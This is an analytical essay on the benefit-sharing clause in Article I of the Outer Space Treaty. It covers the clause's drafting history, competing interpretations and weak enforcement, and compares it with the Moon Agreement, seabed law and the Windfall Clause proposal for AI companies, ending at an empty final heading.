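# The benefit clause in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty as a model for sharing the benefits of AI

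## What Article I says and how it has been read

The UN General Assembly adopted the Outer Space Treaty, the founding agreement of international space law, in December 1966. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, counted 113 states that had ratified it. Article I opens with a commitment that space activity will benefit every country, including those that have never launched anything into space.

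That commitment is why a Cold War treaty comes up in debates about AI. A few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and they may gain enormously from a technology said to be for everyone. The same worry has returned in space. Deplano warns that a first-come, first-served market in space mining and manufacturing could widen the economic gap between countries that have the money and technology to take part and those that do not. Several proposals would oblige those who profit from AI to share the proceeds. The best known, the Windfall Clause, is a binding promise by an AI company to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. Article I is an early case of states writing such a duty into law, in very general words.

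### The text

The first paragraph of Article I, the benefit clause, requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever "their degree of economic or scientific development". It also makes this activity "the province of all mankind".

The rest of the article gives every state the freedom to explore and use space, without discrimination and on a basis of equality, and to go to any area of the Moon or another celestial body. It also provides for freedom of scientific investigation and requires states to encourage international cooperation in it.

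Two other articles bear on who may gain from space. Article II bars states from acquiring any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which need the state's authorisation and continuing supervision. Companies cannot join the treaty, so any obligations the benefit clause creates for them apply through their governments. The negotiators had more difficulty with the benefit clause than with these two articles, whose wording they accepted on 1 and 2 August 1966, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966).

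### How the clause got into the treaty

Deplano traces the clause to a 1963 Soviet draft, under which states would explore space "for the benefit and in the interests of the whole of mankind". On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which opens by recognising a "common interest of all mankind" in the progress of space exploration and includes a version of the benefit clause among its principles. The Declaration was not binding in the way a treaty is. In *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons nevertheless took it as evidence of what states already accepted as customary law.

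The main debate took place in the summer of 1966, when the legal subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) met in Geneva to negotiate a treaty from two drafts. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered outer space as a whole and put the benefit sentence in Article I. *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis by Töpfer (2026), traces the debate through the meeting records. On 20 July the Indian delegate observed that the sentence "did not seem to lay down a legal obligation". Italy and France wanted to move it to the preamble, where states set out their aims without taking on obligations. Töpfer's source for this is the COPUOS *Summary record of the sixty-fourth meeting* (1966), which covers the meeting of 21 July. The Soviet delegate replied that the sentence had already stood in the legal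 body of the 1963 Declaration. That argument won, and the sentence stayed in the operative text.

The British delegate had difficulty with the phrase "the province of all mankind" in Article I and asked what it meant legally. Nobody answered in the general debate. A working group took over the drafting from 27 July to 3 August, but no verbatim record of its talks is available, so it is not known whether the question was answered there. The French delegate asked whether "use" included exploitation, which "would involve far more complex issues". The Soviet delegate replied that the treaty would cover human activity on celestial bodies as a whole. That is broad enough to include mining, though the delegate did not mention it.

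On 22 July the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed its own version of the paragraph. Under it, states engaged in space exploration would "undertake to accord facilities and to provide possibilities" to countries without space programmes, so that these countries could take part in exploration and gain practical benefits for their economic and social development. The proposal specified which states had to help and which would receive help, though not how much. The final treaty contains no comparable duty. A Soviet text dated 29 July kept only the general formula, to which the adopted treaty adds the words about economic and scientific development.

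Governments seem to have left the negotiation with different ideas of what they had agreed. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1493rd Meeting* (1966) records the closing debate of 17 December, in which Canada listed the benefit clause among the four features of the treaty it considered most important. Kenya's delegate expected the treaty to ensure that the benefits of exploration would reach everyone. Belgium's delegate said that some of the treaty's principles were so general that only separate conventions could give them a precise meaning. The resolution to which the treaty was attached also called for further study of how states might use outer space and celestial bodies, so nobody at the meeting thought the economics of space were settled. The committee still approved the treaty unanimously, as did the full Assembly two days later.

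### The words one by one

"Shall" is the ordinary treaty word for a duty, but the content of this duty is much less clear. The treaty defines neither "benefit" nor "interests", and Deplano finds scholars unanimous that the text lacks clarity. Töpfer reads the two nouns cumulatively, because drafters would be unlikely to repeat themselves, and thinks they may point to an actual result, beyond mere consideration for others. Dictionary definitions give this reading only limited support. A firmer clue comes from Deplano's account of the negotiations, in which individual delegations' statements indicate that they meant the clause to cover scientific data and research findings. A country can share these without having less of them, which is not true of money or minerals.

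The benefit clause refers to "all countries", whereas other provisions of the treaty set out duties that the parties owe to one another. A country that never ratified the treaty is therefore among the clause's intended beneficiaries, but this does not give it a way to complain. Deplano argues that any right to a share would hold only between parties to the treaty.

The grammatical subject of the sentence is "the exploration and use of outer space", so the activity is the "province of all mankind". "Province" is the word most often misread, because it sounds like territory and so seems to say that humanity owns space. Töpfer looks in the other official languages for support for the reading based on activity. The French *apanage*, a prerogative, supports it more than the Russian *dostoyanie*, which means a possession or wealth. The failed Egyptian proposal is better evidence. Its first line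 would have had the parties "recognize outer space as the province of mankind", and the negotiators, who had that wording available, instead adopted a text that applied the word to human activity in space.

If humanity owned space, anyone who took something from it might owe humanity a payment. The 1979 Moon Agreement moved in that direction by declaring the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Deplano concludes that, under the 1967 treaty, everyone may use space and nobody owns it, so a state that uses it has no communal owner to compensate.

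### Is it law at all?

Some scholars hold that the clause is only a moral obligation. Deplano links this view to state practice, since states have largely overlooked the duty to share benefits, which makes it look more like an aspiration than a rule. The vague wording also supports this view, because it is unclear what the text forbids if no government can tell when it has violated the clause. The Indian delegate had noticed this problem before the treaty was concluded.

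The case against this view is stronger. The sentence uses mandatory language and stands in the operative part of a binding treaty. Delegates debated moving it to the preamble, where it would have been an aspiration, but decided against it. Töpfer adds the standard principle that a treaty's provisions should be interpreted so as to give them effect. Reading Article I as purely decorative would violate that principle. A duty can also remain in force even if a state ignores it for decades. Christol (1997), a professor of international law, treats even the "province of mankind" phrase as a legal principle, meaning a starting point for legal reasoning.

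Töpfer concludes that the clause binds states but does not compel them to transfer technology or share profits. Showing that the clause is binding therefore does little to settle whether anyone has to pay.

### Three readings

Deplano sorts the scholarly positions on commercial space activity into three groups.

On the negative, or no-harm, reading, a state complies so long as its activities do not damage other states, and it need not share anything. The argument for this reading is that Article I also gives every state an equal right to use space, and Article II leaves space without an owner, so a successful user owes nobody a share. Deplano compares this reasoning to the claims states made under the freedom of the high seas before the UN's 1970 declaration on the seabed. But "benefit" normally means more than the absence of harm. This reading also makes the benefit clause redundant, because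 Article VII already makes states liable for damage and Article IX already requires them to act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties.

The positive, or general-benefit, reading requires activities that benefit all states at once, however unequal the amounts. It takes the word "benefit" at face value and adds no quantities to the text. It also fits the delegates' concern with scientific findings, which can reach every country through publication. The objection is that the state carrying out the activity judges its own compliance. Deplano quotes delegations at COPUOS who argued that any orderly and careful exploration should count as benefiting all countries, because it leads to technological and scientific progress, a standard that almost every launch would meet. Deplano accepts that this standard might be adequate for scientific missions but doubts that it can determine how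 much a commercial operator should share. Another difficulty is theoretical, because the scholars in this group treat space as common property, which is hard to reconcile with Deplano's own conclusion that nobody owns it.

The distributive reading is the most demanding because it requires each state to benefit in substance, which depends on what that state is able to use. Its best support is the phrase about economic and scientific development. A country with no receiving station and no trained analysts gains nothing from free satellite images, so counting it as a beneficiary would be a formality. Töpfer quotes the phrase "substantive rather than only formal equality" from a leading commentary on the treaty by the space lawyer Stephan Hobe.

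But "irrespective of" is more naturally read as forbidding the exclusion of poor countries than as giving them priority. When states later wanted to favour developing countries, they added words to that effect, in the Moon Agreement and again in the non-binding Space Benefits Declaration of 1996. The failed Egyptian proposal also counts against the priority reading, because it shows what a duty to help would have looked like. Some governments want extracted resources shared internationally. Deplano objects that such a duty could not be enforced, because without criteria for the shares nobody can work out which state has lost out. Deplano also rejects an older demand for compulsory cooperation and technology transfer. It would make every mission that a spacefaring state flew alone, or with another spacefaring state, a breach, and the history of space exploration does not support that.

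On balance, the general-benefit reading best fits the words and the drafting record. It gives "benefit" some content, which the no-harm reading does not, and it does not restore a duty that the negotiators left out. It is also very easy to satisfy.

### Ice from the Moon

Suppose a company mines ice near the lunar south pole and sells it to other operators, who split the water into rocket fuel. In one year it makes a profit of $100 million on revenue of $500 million. Its home state is a party to the treaty and has licensed the operation. Assume that selling extracted ice is lawful and that mining counts as "use" under the Soviet delegate's broad answer of 1966. What does the home state owe a country with no space programme?

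If the clause only forbids harm, the home state has to supervise the company to keep it from contaminating the site, damaging anyone's equipment or shutting other countries out of the area. If the mining might interfere with another party's mission, the state must also consult beforehand under Article IX. Once the state has done this, the company keeps its $100 million and the country without a space programme receives nothing.

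If the clause requires a general benefit, the home state must be able to identify a benefit that reaches every country. It could make the company publish its maps of the ice and its measurements of the lunar soil. That would probably be enough, even if many countries had no scientist able to use them. A bolder government might argue that the fuel sales are themselves the benefit because cheaper fuel makes space more accessible to everyone, and nothing in the text clearly rules this out.

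Under the distributive reading, the home state must ensure that the other country is better off in a way it can use. Training for its engineers, a place on a later mission, or cash might count. Cash is the easiest to calculate. One per cent of the profit is $1 million, or about $5,200 for each of the 193 members of the UN. One per cent of the revenue is five times as much, or about $26,000 each. Weighting the shares by need would give the poorest countries more and the rich ones little or nothing. Article I doesn't specify a percentage, whether to apply it to profit or revenue, or how to divide the result. Deplano proposes a proportionality test, which governments and companies would apply case by case to find the appropriate amount. Until states agree on that test or something like it, no one could show from the text of Article I that the home state had sent too little, whether it sent each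 country $5,200, $26,000, or a set of soil measurements.

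## Why the clause is weakly enforced and what it has delivered

To hold a state to a duty to share, one has to know who owes, what triggers the duty, how much they owe, who receives it, who decides, and who can enforce the decision. Article I is fairly good on who owes. In the ice-mining example, the home state does, because Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies.

The benefit clause has such a broad trigger that it is hard to tell when benefits must be shared. In other parts of international law, benefit-sharing rules start from a particular event, such as the collection of useful organisms or the use of a natural resource. Deplano points out that the benefit clause, by contrast, applies to every activity in space. It therefore covers both a weather satellite and a lunar mine, and it doesn't specify an event, such as a launch, sale or first profit, after which benefits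 are due.

The clause does worse on the rest. It doesn't say how much states should share. It names "all countries" as recipients without ranking them, so a government with one training course to offer can't tell from the text whether to give it to Chad or Switzerland. It also appoints nobody to judge or enforce compliance, which leaves each state to judge its own conduct.

### Why a complaint would fail

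Suppose a treaty party with no space programme complains that the ice miner's home state, also a party, has shared nothing. Deplano grants that, on the most demanding view of the clause, every party has a legal interest in the others' compliance. But only a state injured by the breach has a right to enforce the clause, and without a criterion for shares, the complainant cannot show that it has been injured. The treaty's 111 other parties could bring the same complaint, but they would have the same difficulty proving injury.

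There is also no obvious place to bring such a claim. The treaty sets up no body to distribute benefits and no tribunal for space disputes, and Deplano finds that courts have played no significant role in developing space law. International judges may decide a case on fairness rather than law, but only if both states consent, and the home state would have little reason to agree.

Article VII, on liability for damage, does not help enforce the benefit clause either. In a report on the treaty dated 18 April 1967, quoted in *SPS International Agreements*, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that Article VII "pertains only to physical, nonelectronic damage" to a signatory's citizens or property. A country that missed out on a benefit has not suffered such damage.

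National law offers little more. Töpfer looked for the clause in domestic space legislation and found that the laws of Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom refer to international commitments, or implement the treaty, without reproducing its language. Russia's 1993 space law came closer by listing "solving global problems of mankind" among its purposes, but a 1996 amendment removed the phrase. Governments use such language more readily in policy papers. Germany's 2010 space strategy had the motto "Into space for the benefit of humankind", which put no legal obligation on companies.

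### The Moon Agreement

States first tried to fill the gap with the Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979. Article 4 repeats the benefit clause. Article 11, which contains the common heritage principle, commits the parties to set up an international regime for mining when mining "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's main purposes would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

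This was progress on two of the questions. The recipients were now the parties to the agreement, and negotiations would begin when mining was about to become feasible. The agreement left the amount and the decision-making to a later treaty. Even its guidance on shares was hard to apply, because the countries with the greatest needs have usually contributed least to lunar exploration, and Article 11 sets no relative weights for need and contribution.

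States never negotiated the later treaty. According to Töpfer, the General Assembly decided in 1994 that it was not yet time. Deplano reports that only 17 states had ratified the Moon Agreement by 2023, none of them a major spacefaring state. Töpfer attributes the few ratifications to the common heritage principle and to demands for compulsory technology transfer, some real and some only perceived. That explains why spacefaring states were reluctant, but most developing countries also stayed out, although they stood to gain. Deplano takes this as a sign that they did not support the agreement's underlying ideas. They may also have thought a share would be worth little in a regime that included none of the likely miners.

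### The Space Benefits Declaration

A group of delegations raised benefit-sharing again in COPUOS in 1986, and it went on the agenda two years later. The UN Secretary-General then asked governments for their views on the clause and for the laws and agreements they had made under it. Thirty states replied, and Töpfer finds two broad camps among them. One wanted concrete mechanisms, such as technology transfer, training, access to data, participation in programmes and financial help. Chile claimed a "right to share in the benefits of space activities" and argued that the lack of mechanisms was no reason to deny that right.

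The other camp preferred voluntary cooperation and bilateral agreements, and it included the Soviet Union, the clause's original sponsor. The United States was the most cautious and wanted to study existing laws and practice before drawing conclusions. Most of the states that asked for stronger rules were not yet spacefaring. Thirty replies are limited evidence of what the parties as a whole believed, especially since France, the United Kingdom and China did not answer the questions about the clause itself. But the replies do show that states were already divided by launch capability.

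In April 1991 Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and seven other developing countries proposed principles that included wide obligations to transfer space technology. Töpfer connects the proposal to the New International Economic Order, a campaign at the UN to narrow the gap between developed and developing countries. After three years of deadlock, Germany and France offered a counterproposal, which stressed that cooperation was advantageous and not legally required.

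The compromise became the Space Benefits Declaration of December 1996. It asks states to take "particular account" of the needs of developing countries, and its goals for cooperation are to advance space science, build space capabilities in interested states, and exchange expertise and technology on mutually acceptable terms. But it leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation", so a spacefaring state can choose its partner, the project and the terms, or decline to cooperate.

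The drafters also changed the subject of the benefit sentence. The treaty says that "the exploration and use of outer space" must benefit all countries, whereas the Declaration says this of "international cooperation" in exploration and use. Read literally, the new sentence does not cover a state that explores or uses space on its own.

Scholars disagree about whether the Declaration settles the meaning of Article I. Töpfer thinks it counts as a subsequent agreement between the parties, which the law of treaties allows interpreters to take into account even if the agreement is not binding. The Declaration's title echoes the benefit clause, its preamble mentions facilitating the clause's application, and it came out of an agenda item on that subject. Deplano disagrees. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, which means only that nobody called for a vote, and Deplano finds no evidence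 in the negotiations that states meant to agree on an interpretation of the treaty.

Töpfer is more convincing about the Declaration's purpose, and Deplano about how much commitment lay behind it. Their disagreement matters less than one might expect, because even if the Declaration is an authoritative interpretation of Article I, it confirms that states may decide for themselves how to share. Developing countries would gain an official reading of the clause but lose the argument that it entitles them to anything definite.

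### Means, conduct and result

Deplano sees three successive claims in governments' statements about the clause since the mid-1980s. Under each claim, the clause would impose a different kind of duty, and a state would breach it at a different point.

The argument in the 1980s was that if every country has an equal right to benefit, every country needs the technology to run its own missions, and countries that have it must share it. In Deplano's terms, this is a duty of means, because it prescribes the steps a state must take and any other course is a breach. The ice miner's home state would breach it as soon as mining began without a partner from a country that lacked the technology, even if the mine did some good in another way.

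Under the reading that prevailed by the mid-1990s, every state may go to space, cooperation is voluntary, and states should avoid wasting money by duplicating one another's work. Deplano classes the obligation as a duty of conduct, under which a state must make a careful effort but may choose how. A state breaches this duty if it acts without due care, whether deliberately or through negligence. A home state that licensed the mine without considering any other country's interests might be at fault. One that considered them, published the soil data and kept good records would probably have met the duty.

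From about 2000, some states claimed access to the resources and wanted an international mechanism to coordinate mining and share what it produced. This reading makes the clause a duty of result, so the home state would breach it if other countries received none of the ice, even if it had acted carefully and with good intentions. As Deplano points out, this treats the ice as collective property, which the 1967 treaty does not.

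States' behaviour best fits the duty of conduct. The states in the American-led Artemis programme and their rivals China and Russia, which are planning a lunar station, take much the same approach. Both groups expect whoever arrives first to use the resources, and both commit to sharing scientific findings as appropriate.

### Mining laws and the COPUOS working group

While COPUOS held discussions, governments interested in mining passed their own laws. Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026) trace the sequence in *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*. In 2015 the United States promoted its citizens' right to recover space resources commercially, subject to its international obligations and without claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg followed with a law in 2017. In April 2020 a US executive order rejected the view that space is a global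 commons. That October, the United States and its partners announced the Artemis Accords, which maintain that mining can comply with the Outer Space Treaty.

These measures gave companies and their investors some of the certainty they wanted. They also put supporters of benefit-sharing at a disadvantage, because any new international rule would now have to take something away from governments that had already given their companies permission to proceed.

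COPUOS set up a working group on space resource activities in 2021. Its mandate, reproduced in *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), mentions benefit-sharing only as a possible area for further work. Submissions to the group show that the wording of Article I now settles little about benefit-sharing. In a 2023 paper quoted by Töpfer, Russia relied on the clause to demand "equal and equitable sharing" of the benefits of mining. The United States quoted the same clause in its paper but made no such demand. According to Deplano, Luxembourg and the Netherlands proposed that operators "should be encouraged to provide for benefit sharing", and specified that this did not include compulsory payments.

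In July 2025, the group's chair and vice-chair circulated a revised text, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025). They repeat the benefit clause in the preamble and ask states to share scientific and technical data, but give no rule for dividing money or minerals. They include "equitable sharing" in a list of fifteen subjects that states might take up if they later revise the principles. That list is in the part of the document reserved for provisions without a common understanding, so delegations had not yet agreed even to name equitable sharing as a subject for possible later discussion.

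The mining states had not got everything they wanted either. The same part of the draft states that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, but that sentence still lacked a common understanding in the October 2025 version, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

In April 2026, Freeland reported on the group's progress in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The chairs were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, and the group hoped for consensus by 2027. Even with consensus, the principles would be recommendations. The mood in the parent committee, COPUOS, was not promising. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space governance, describes an attempt at the committee's 2026 session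 to replace explicit references to developing countries. China and several other delegations objected, and the alternatives failed to win consensus.

### Deplano's proportionality test

Deplano's test borrows from the law on shared rivers, underground water and the atmosphere, and it has three parts.

The operator must act reasonably. In working out what it can afford to share, it may count the dividends it owes investors and the cost of maintaining its equipment. It should extract only what its project needs, so that it doesn't shut others out, and follow any relevant past practice. It must also assess the risks beforehand and avoid significant harm to other states. It must try to get the greatest benefit from whatever it shares, judged mainly by how much this helps other countries build their own space sectors. Deplano suggests giving a small-satellite training package to the UN Programme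 on Space Applications, which could spread it across several countries.

The test would improve on the bare clause. A company would have to give reasons and evidence for its decisions, and a decision made without any would be a breach. An operator that bypassed the UN programme or a similar body would have to justify its choice.

But the test is hard to apply to the ice mine. The company has made a profit of $100 million and offers the UN programme a training course that costs $200,000, or 0.2 per cent of that profit. It shows that the rest is committed to dividends and a new drill. The test provides no scale for judging whether $200,000 or $2 million would be proportionate, and the party with the most to lose from a high figure makes the first assessment. Past practice is no help because, as Deplano acknowledges, there is none for space resources. Even sharing nothing is not necessarily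 a breach.

Deplano argues that a court could enforce the test because it rests on general principles of law that courts already apply. The test would give judges a standard to apply, but it would not give them jurisdiction. Identifying an injured state would also remain almost as hard as before, because the operator chooses whom to help. A country that the operator passed over could complain that the choice was arbitrary, but could hardly claim that it was entitled to the training course.

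### What countries have received

The benefit clause has had some practical effect, nearly all of it in training, data and services. In 1968 the UN held its first conference on space, with the stated aim of finding out how far countries without space programmes could enjoy the practical benefits. A proposal by a delegate from Sierra Leone led the General Assembly to call, in December 1969, for the appointment of a single full-time official, "a qualified individual", to promote space applications.

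The UN Programme on Space Applications followed in 1971. It ran expert meetings, training courses and fellowships on subjects such as remote sensing, satellite communications and meteorology. At a UN conference in 1982, states added technical advice on request and asked the programme to help developing countries build their own technological base. At another in 1999, they moved it towards operational projects and partnerships with universities and industry. Access to Space for All, which began in 2018, helps countries with limited capabilities to use research facilities and develop satellites.

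Töpfer treats this record as evidence that states understand the clause as committing them to widen access to knowledge and applications, but not to share the proceeds of a mission. This fairly describes what they agreed to fund. It is less certain that they acted because they thought the law required it, since governments also support training schemes for diplomacy, trade and goodwill.

Satellite communications affected everyday life more. Two intergovernmental organisations, Intelsat in the West and Intersputnik in the Soviet bloc, took their treaty form in 1971. Both founding agreements invoke the Outer Space Treaty, and when the UN asked for examples of the benefit clause at work, the United States named Intelsat and the Soviet Union named Intersputnik. The clause was not solely responsible, because the General Assembly had already called in 1961, before the treaty existed, for satellite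 communications to be available to the nations of the world. Members of these organisations could also see what service they were getting and from whom, which Article I leaves open.

Countries have also obtained technology through contracts. Under a 2013 memorandum that Deplano cites, a French company building a satellite for Brazil had to train selected Brazilian engineers and transfer a limited amount of technology. Japan and Rwanda made a similar arrangement for small satellites in 2018. The European Union has supported satellite-based air traffic services for 18 African countries since 2018. In each case the recipient knows what the other side has promised, which no country can work out from the benefit clause.

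### The seabed and the high seas

The law of the sea covers benefit-sharing more fully than space law does. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, rights in the minerals of the deep seabed belong to humankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. Deplano gives this idea of common ownership as the main reason the seabed has a benefit-sharing institution and space does not.

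A 2021 technical study for the Authority's finance committee proposes starting from each country's share of the total population and giving extra weight to poorer countries. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a country of 60 million people and a poorer one of 40 million divide $9 million. By population alone, the poorer country gets $3.6 million. If the formula counts each of its people three times, its weighted population is 120 million against 60 million, and it gets $6 million. Diplomats can argue about the weight, but once they choose one, any government can check its payment.

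In 2021, 27 years after the convention entered into force, there were still no royalties to divide under the formula because nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. When royalties come, the Authority must first cover its administrative expenses since 1998 and compensate developing countries whose export earnings suffer from seabed mining. Deplano expects the remainder to be too small to correct inequalities between states in the foreseeable future.

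The high seas biodiversity agreement, which states finalised in 2023, deals with marine life in waters beyond national control. The draft that Deplano examined sets up a committee on access and benefit-sharing and empowers a conference of the parties to decide on monetary benefits, so countries that want a larger share will have a forum in which to ask for it.

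## The Windfall Clause measured against Article I

The space and ocean treaties are agreements between governments, whereas the Windfall Clause would start with companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that an AI company sign a binding promise while enormous profits are still unlikely. A formula would set what the company owes in any later year, based on its profits relative to the world economy. A separate body, the distributor, would receive the money and spend it for the benefit of people everywhere.

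O'Keefe and colleagues looked for precedents in corporate giving, sovereign wealth funds and private philanthropy, but did not cite the Outer Space Treaty. Others have made the comparison. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) name the Windfall Clause as one way to share AI's benefits, and warn that international benefit-sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. They think, for example, that poorer countries have been left behind despite the UN's call for space exploration to benefit all humankind.

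### What a company would owe

Like an income tax, the formula divides profit into brackets and applies each rate only to the profit inside its bracket. The brackets are set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, so the thresholds rise as the world gets richer. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as an illustration. In their example, a company makes $5 trillion before tax in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

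| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of the profit. The 1 per cent rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get the company used to paying, and the distributor used to spending, before the sums become large.

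The Windfall Clause settles three of the six questions that Article I handles badly, namely who owes, when and how much. The company that signed owes money once its profit reaches 0.1 per cent of gross world product, and anyone with the company's accounts and a World Bank estimate of world output can calculate the amount. The lunar ice miner with $100 million in profit would owe nothing. Even in 2018, when the world economy was smaller, its profit would have had to be more than 850 times larger to reach the first threshold.

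The amount owed under the Windfall Clause depends heavily on how concentrated the profits are. Suppose AI companies together earn 9 per cent of gross world product. If one company earns all of it, it owes about 1.6 per cent of gross world product. If ten companies earn 0.9 per cent each, they owe 0.08 per cent in total, a twentieth as much. The difference is deliberate, because O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for extreme concentration. But a country with no AI industry is just as badly off in the second case as in the first.

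### Signing before anyone is rich

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing the Windfall Clause in 2019 would have cost a company an expected $649 million. They assume a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which the company would owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, and multiplying by the 1 per cent chance gives the expected cost. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in cash that year.

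The figure is low mostly because the odds of a windfall are low. If the odds were 10 per cent, signing would cost about $6.5 billion, so a company has much more to lose by signing once it expects a windfall.

American corporate law also favours signing early. Directors must act in the company's interests, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge share options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. By the same reasoning, directors who waited until windfall profits were imminent might no longer be free to make the promise.

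In space, by contrast, governments agreed on the principle first and left its content for later. By the time mining is feasible, the likely miners will know who they are and have good reason to insist on sharing little or nothing. An early formula might also have failed, since in 1967 it was already easy to guess which two countries would reach the Moon first, but it would have required them to give up only money that nobody yet had.

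One precedent in the Windfall Clause report is a company's attempt to share a windfall it had already made. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits on uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor declined, so as not to draw attention to the size of the profits. The case is also an argument for having a recipient with a legal right to the money.

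### Who would receive the money

The clause is much less definite about who receives the money and who decides. O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor that is effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies, and they admit that these aims can conflict. They leave open whether to divide the money by country or by population, and whether poorer states should get more. They sketch three bodies that could distribute the money.

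The first, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would have experts in fields such as public health and economics make grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar. Its managers would come from different countries, and rules could stop them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own. A contract could give an outside party the right to sue them for misusing the money. This is probably the best design for poor countries, where a dollar goes furthest, but it wouldn't guarantee anyone in those countries a vote.

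The second, a Windfall Trust, would make every living person, or every adult, an equal beneficiary. It is the easiest to explain and the most clearly for everyone. But the $488.12 billion in the example, split among ten billion people, would give each only about $49 per year. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite evidence from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good than cash.

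The third, an AI for Good Fund, would pay specialist teams to use AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are aims governments have agreed on, such as ending hunger. National governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share control of its board. That would give governments a voice, but it would also bring their usual disagreements onto the board.

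Any of these bodies would have to face the argument over need and contribution that states never resolved for the Moon. Under the Windfall Clause, though, a disagreement over who gets the money would not cast doubt on how much the company has to pay.

### What a contract can enforce

The distributor would be the other party to the contract, so it could sue a company that failed to pay. American courts have often enforced promises to charities even when the donor got nothing in return, particularly where the charity had acted in reliance on the promise. Setting up a distributor would count as such reliance. Small early payments would also help, as evidence that the company meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues read Delaware law as giving shareholders who objected about three years from the signing to bring a challenge.

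No country could bring such a claim under Article I. But the treaty applies to companies through their governments, whether or not the companies agree, while the Windfall Clause is a contract that binds only the companies that sign it. If only one company makes a fortune and it never signed, the distributor cannot sue it.

OpenAI's profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows why it matters to whom a company promises its excess profits. (OpenAI helped to fund their work and employed O'Keefe.) In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times their investment, with anything above the limit going to the non-profit that controlled the company. It abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which gave investors ordinary shares and the non-profit a stake of about a quarter. A distributor independent of OpenAI would have had less reason than the non-profit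 to agree to the change, and could have gone to court to stop it.

### Objections

Perhaps no company with a real chance of a windfall would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company that refuses may not keep the money anyway, because mass unemployment and extreme wealth would create pressure for heavy taxes or expropriation. Signing also brings immediate benefits, such as goodwill and easier recruitment, while the costs come much later, if at all. This might persuade a company with modest prospects. But they also observe that willingness to sign should fall as the chance of a windfall rises, so a signature is evidence that the company does not expect a windfall soon. That is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, since the companies it most needs are the least likely to join.

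A company that has signed might move its profits out of reach, but there are better replies to this objection. The contract can cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn the money, which blocks the most common route. Paying the profits out as dividends first would generally be unlawful, because a company has to allow for its debts before paying dividends. Selling the valuable AI system to a company outside the clause would not avoid the obligation either, because the sale price would count as profit.

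Heavy spending is harder to deal with, because a company that puts its income into data centres and research may report little profit while becoming enormously valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using stock-market value instead of profit, but the company might then owe money in a year when it had made a loss. They also concede that a company rich enough to trigger the clause might be powerful enough to defeat or corrupt the courts. Among other defences, they suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation.

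Profits may also never reach the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this because they intend the clause for an unlikely case and expect other policies to deal with other cases. That is fair, but it makes the clause a kind of insurance and a poor substitute for regular benefit-sharing.

The governments of the countries where AI companies are based could tax the windfall first, and a private contract cannot stop them. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way for when taxation falls short. O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome a well-designed global tax in place of the clause, but they expect national taxes to benefit mostly the citizens of the country that collects them. In an earlier, shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested releasing companies from their promise if tax and donations together became too heavy. That would make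 signing safer for the company, but it would also let the home government keep money meant for the rest of the world by raising its taxes.

A government could go further and nationalise the company or forbid the transfer. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that other countries would object, because they would lose their share. Those countries would rely on diplomatic pressure, much as they do under Article I.

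### Would the clause make AI safer?

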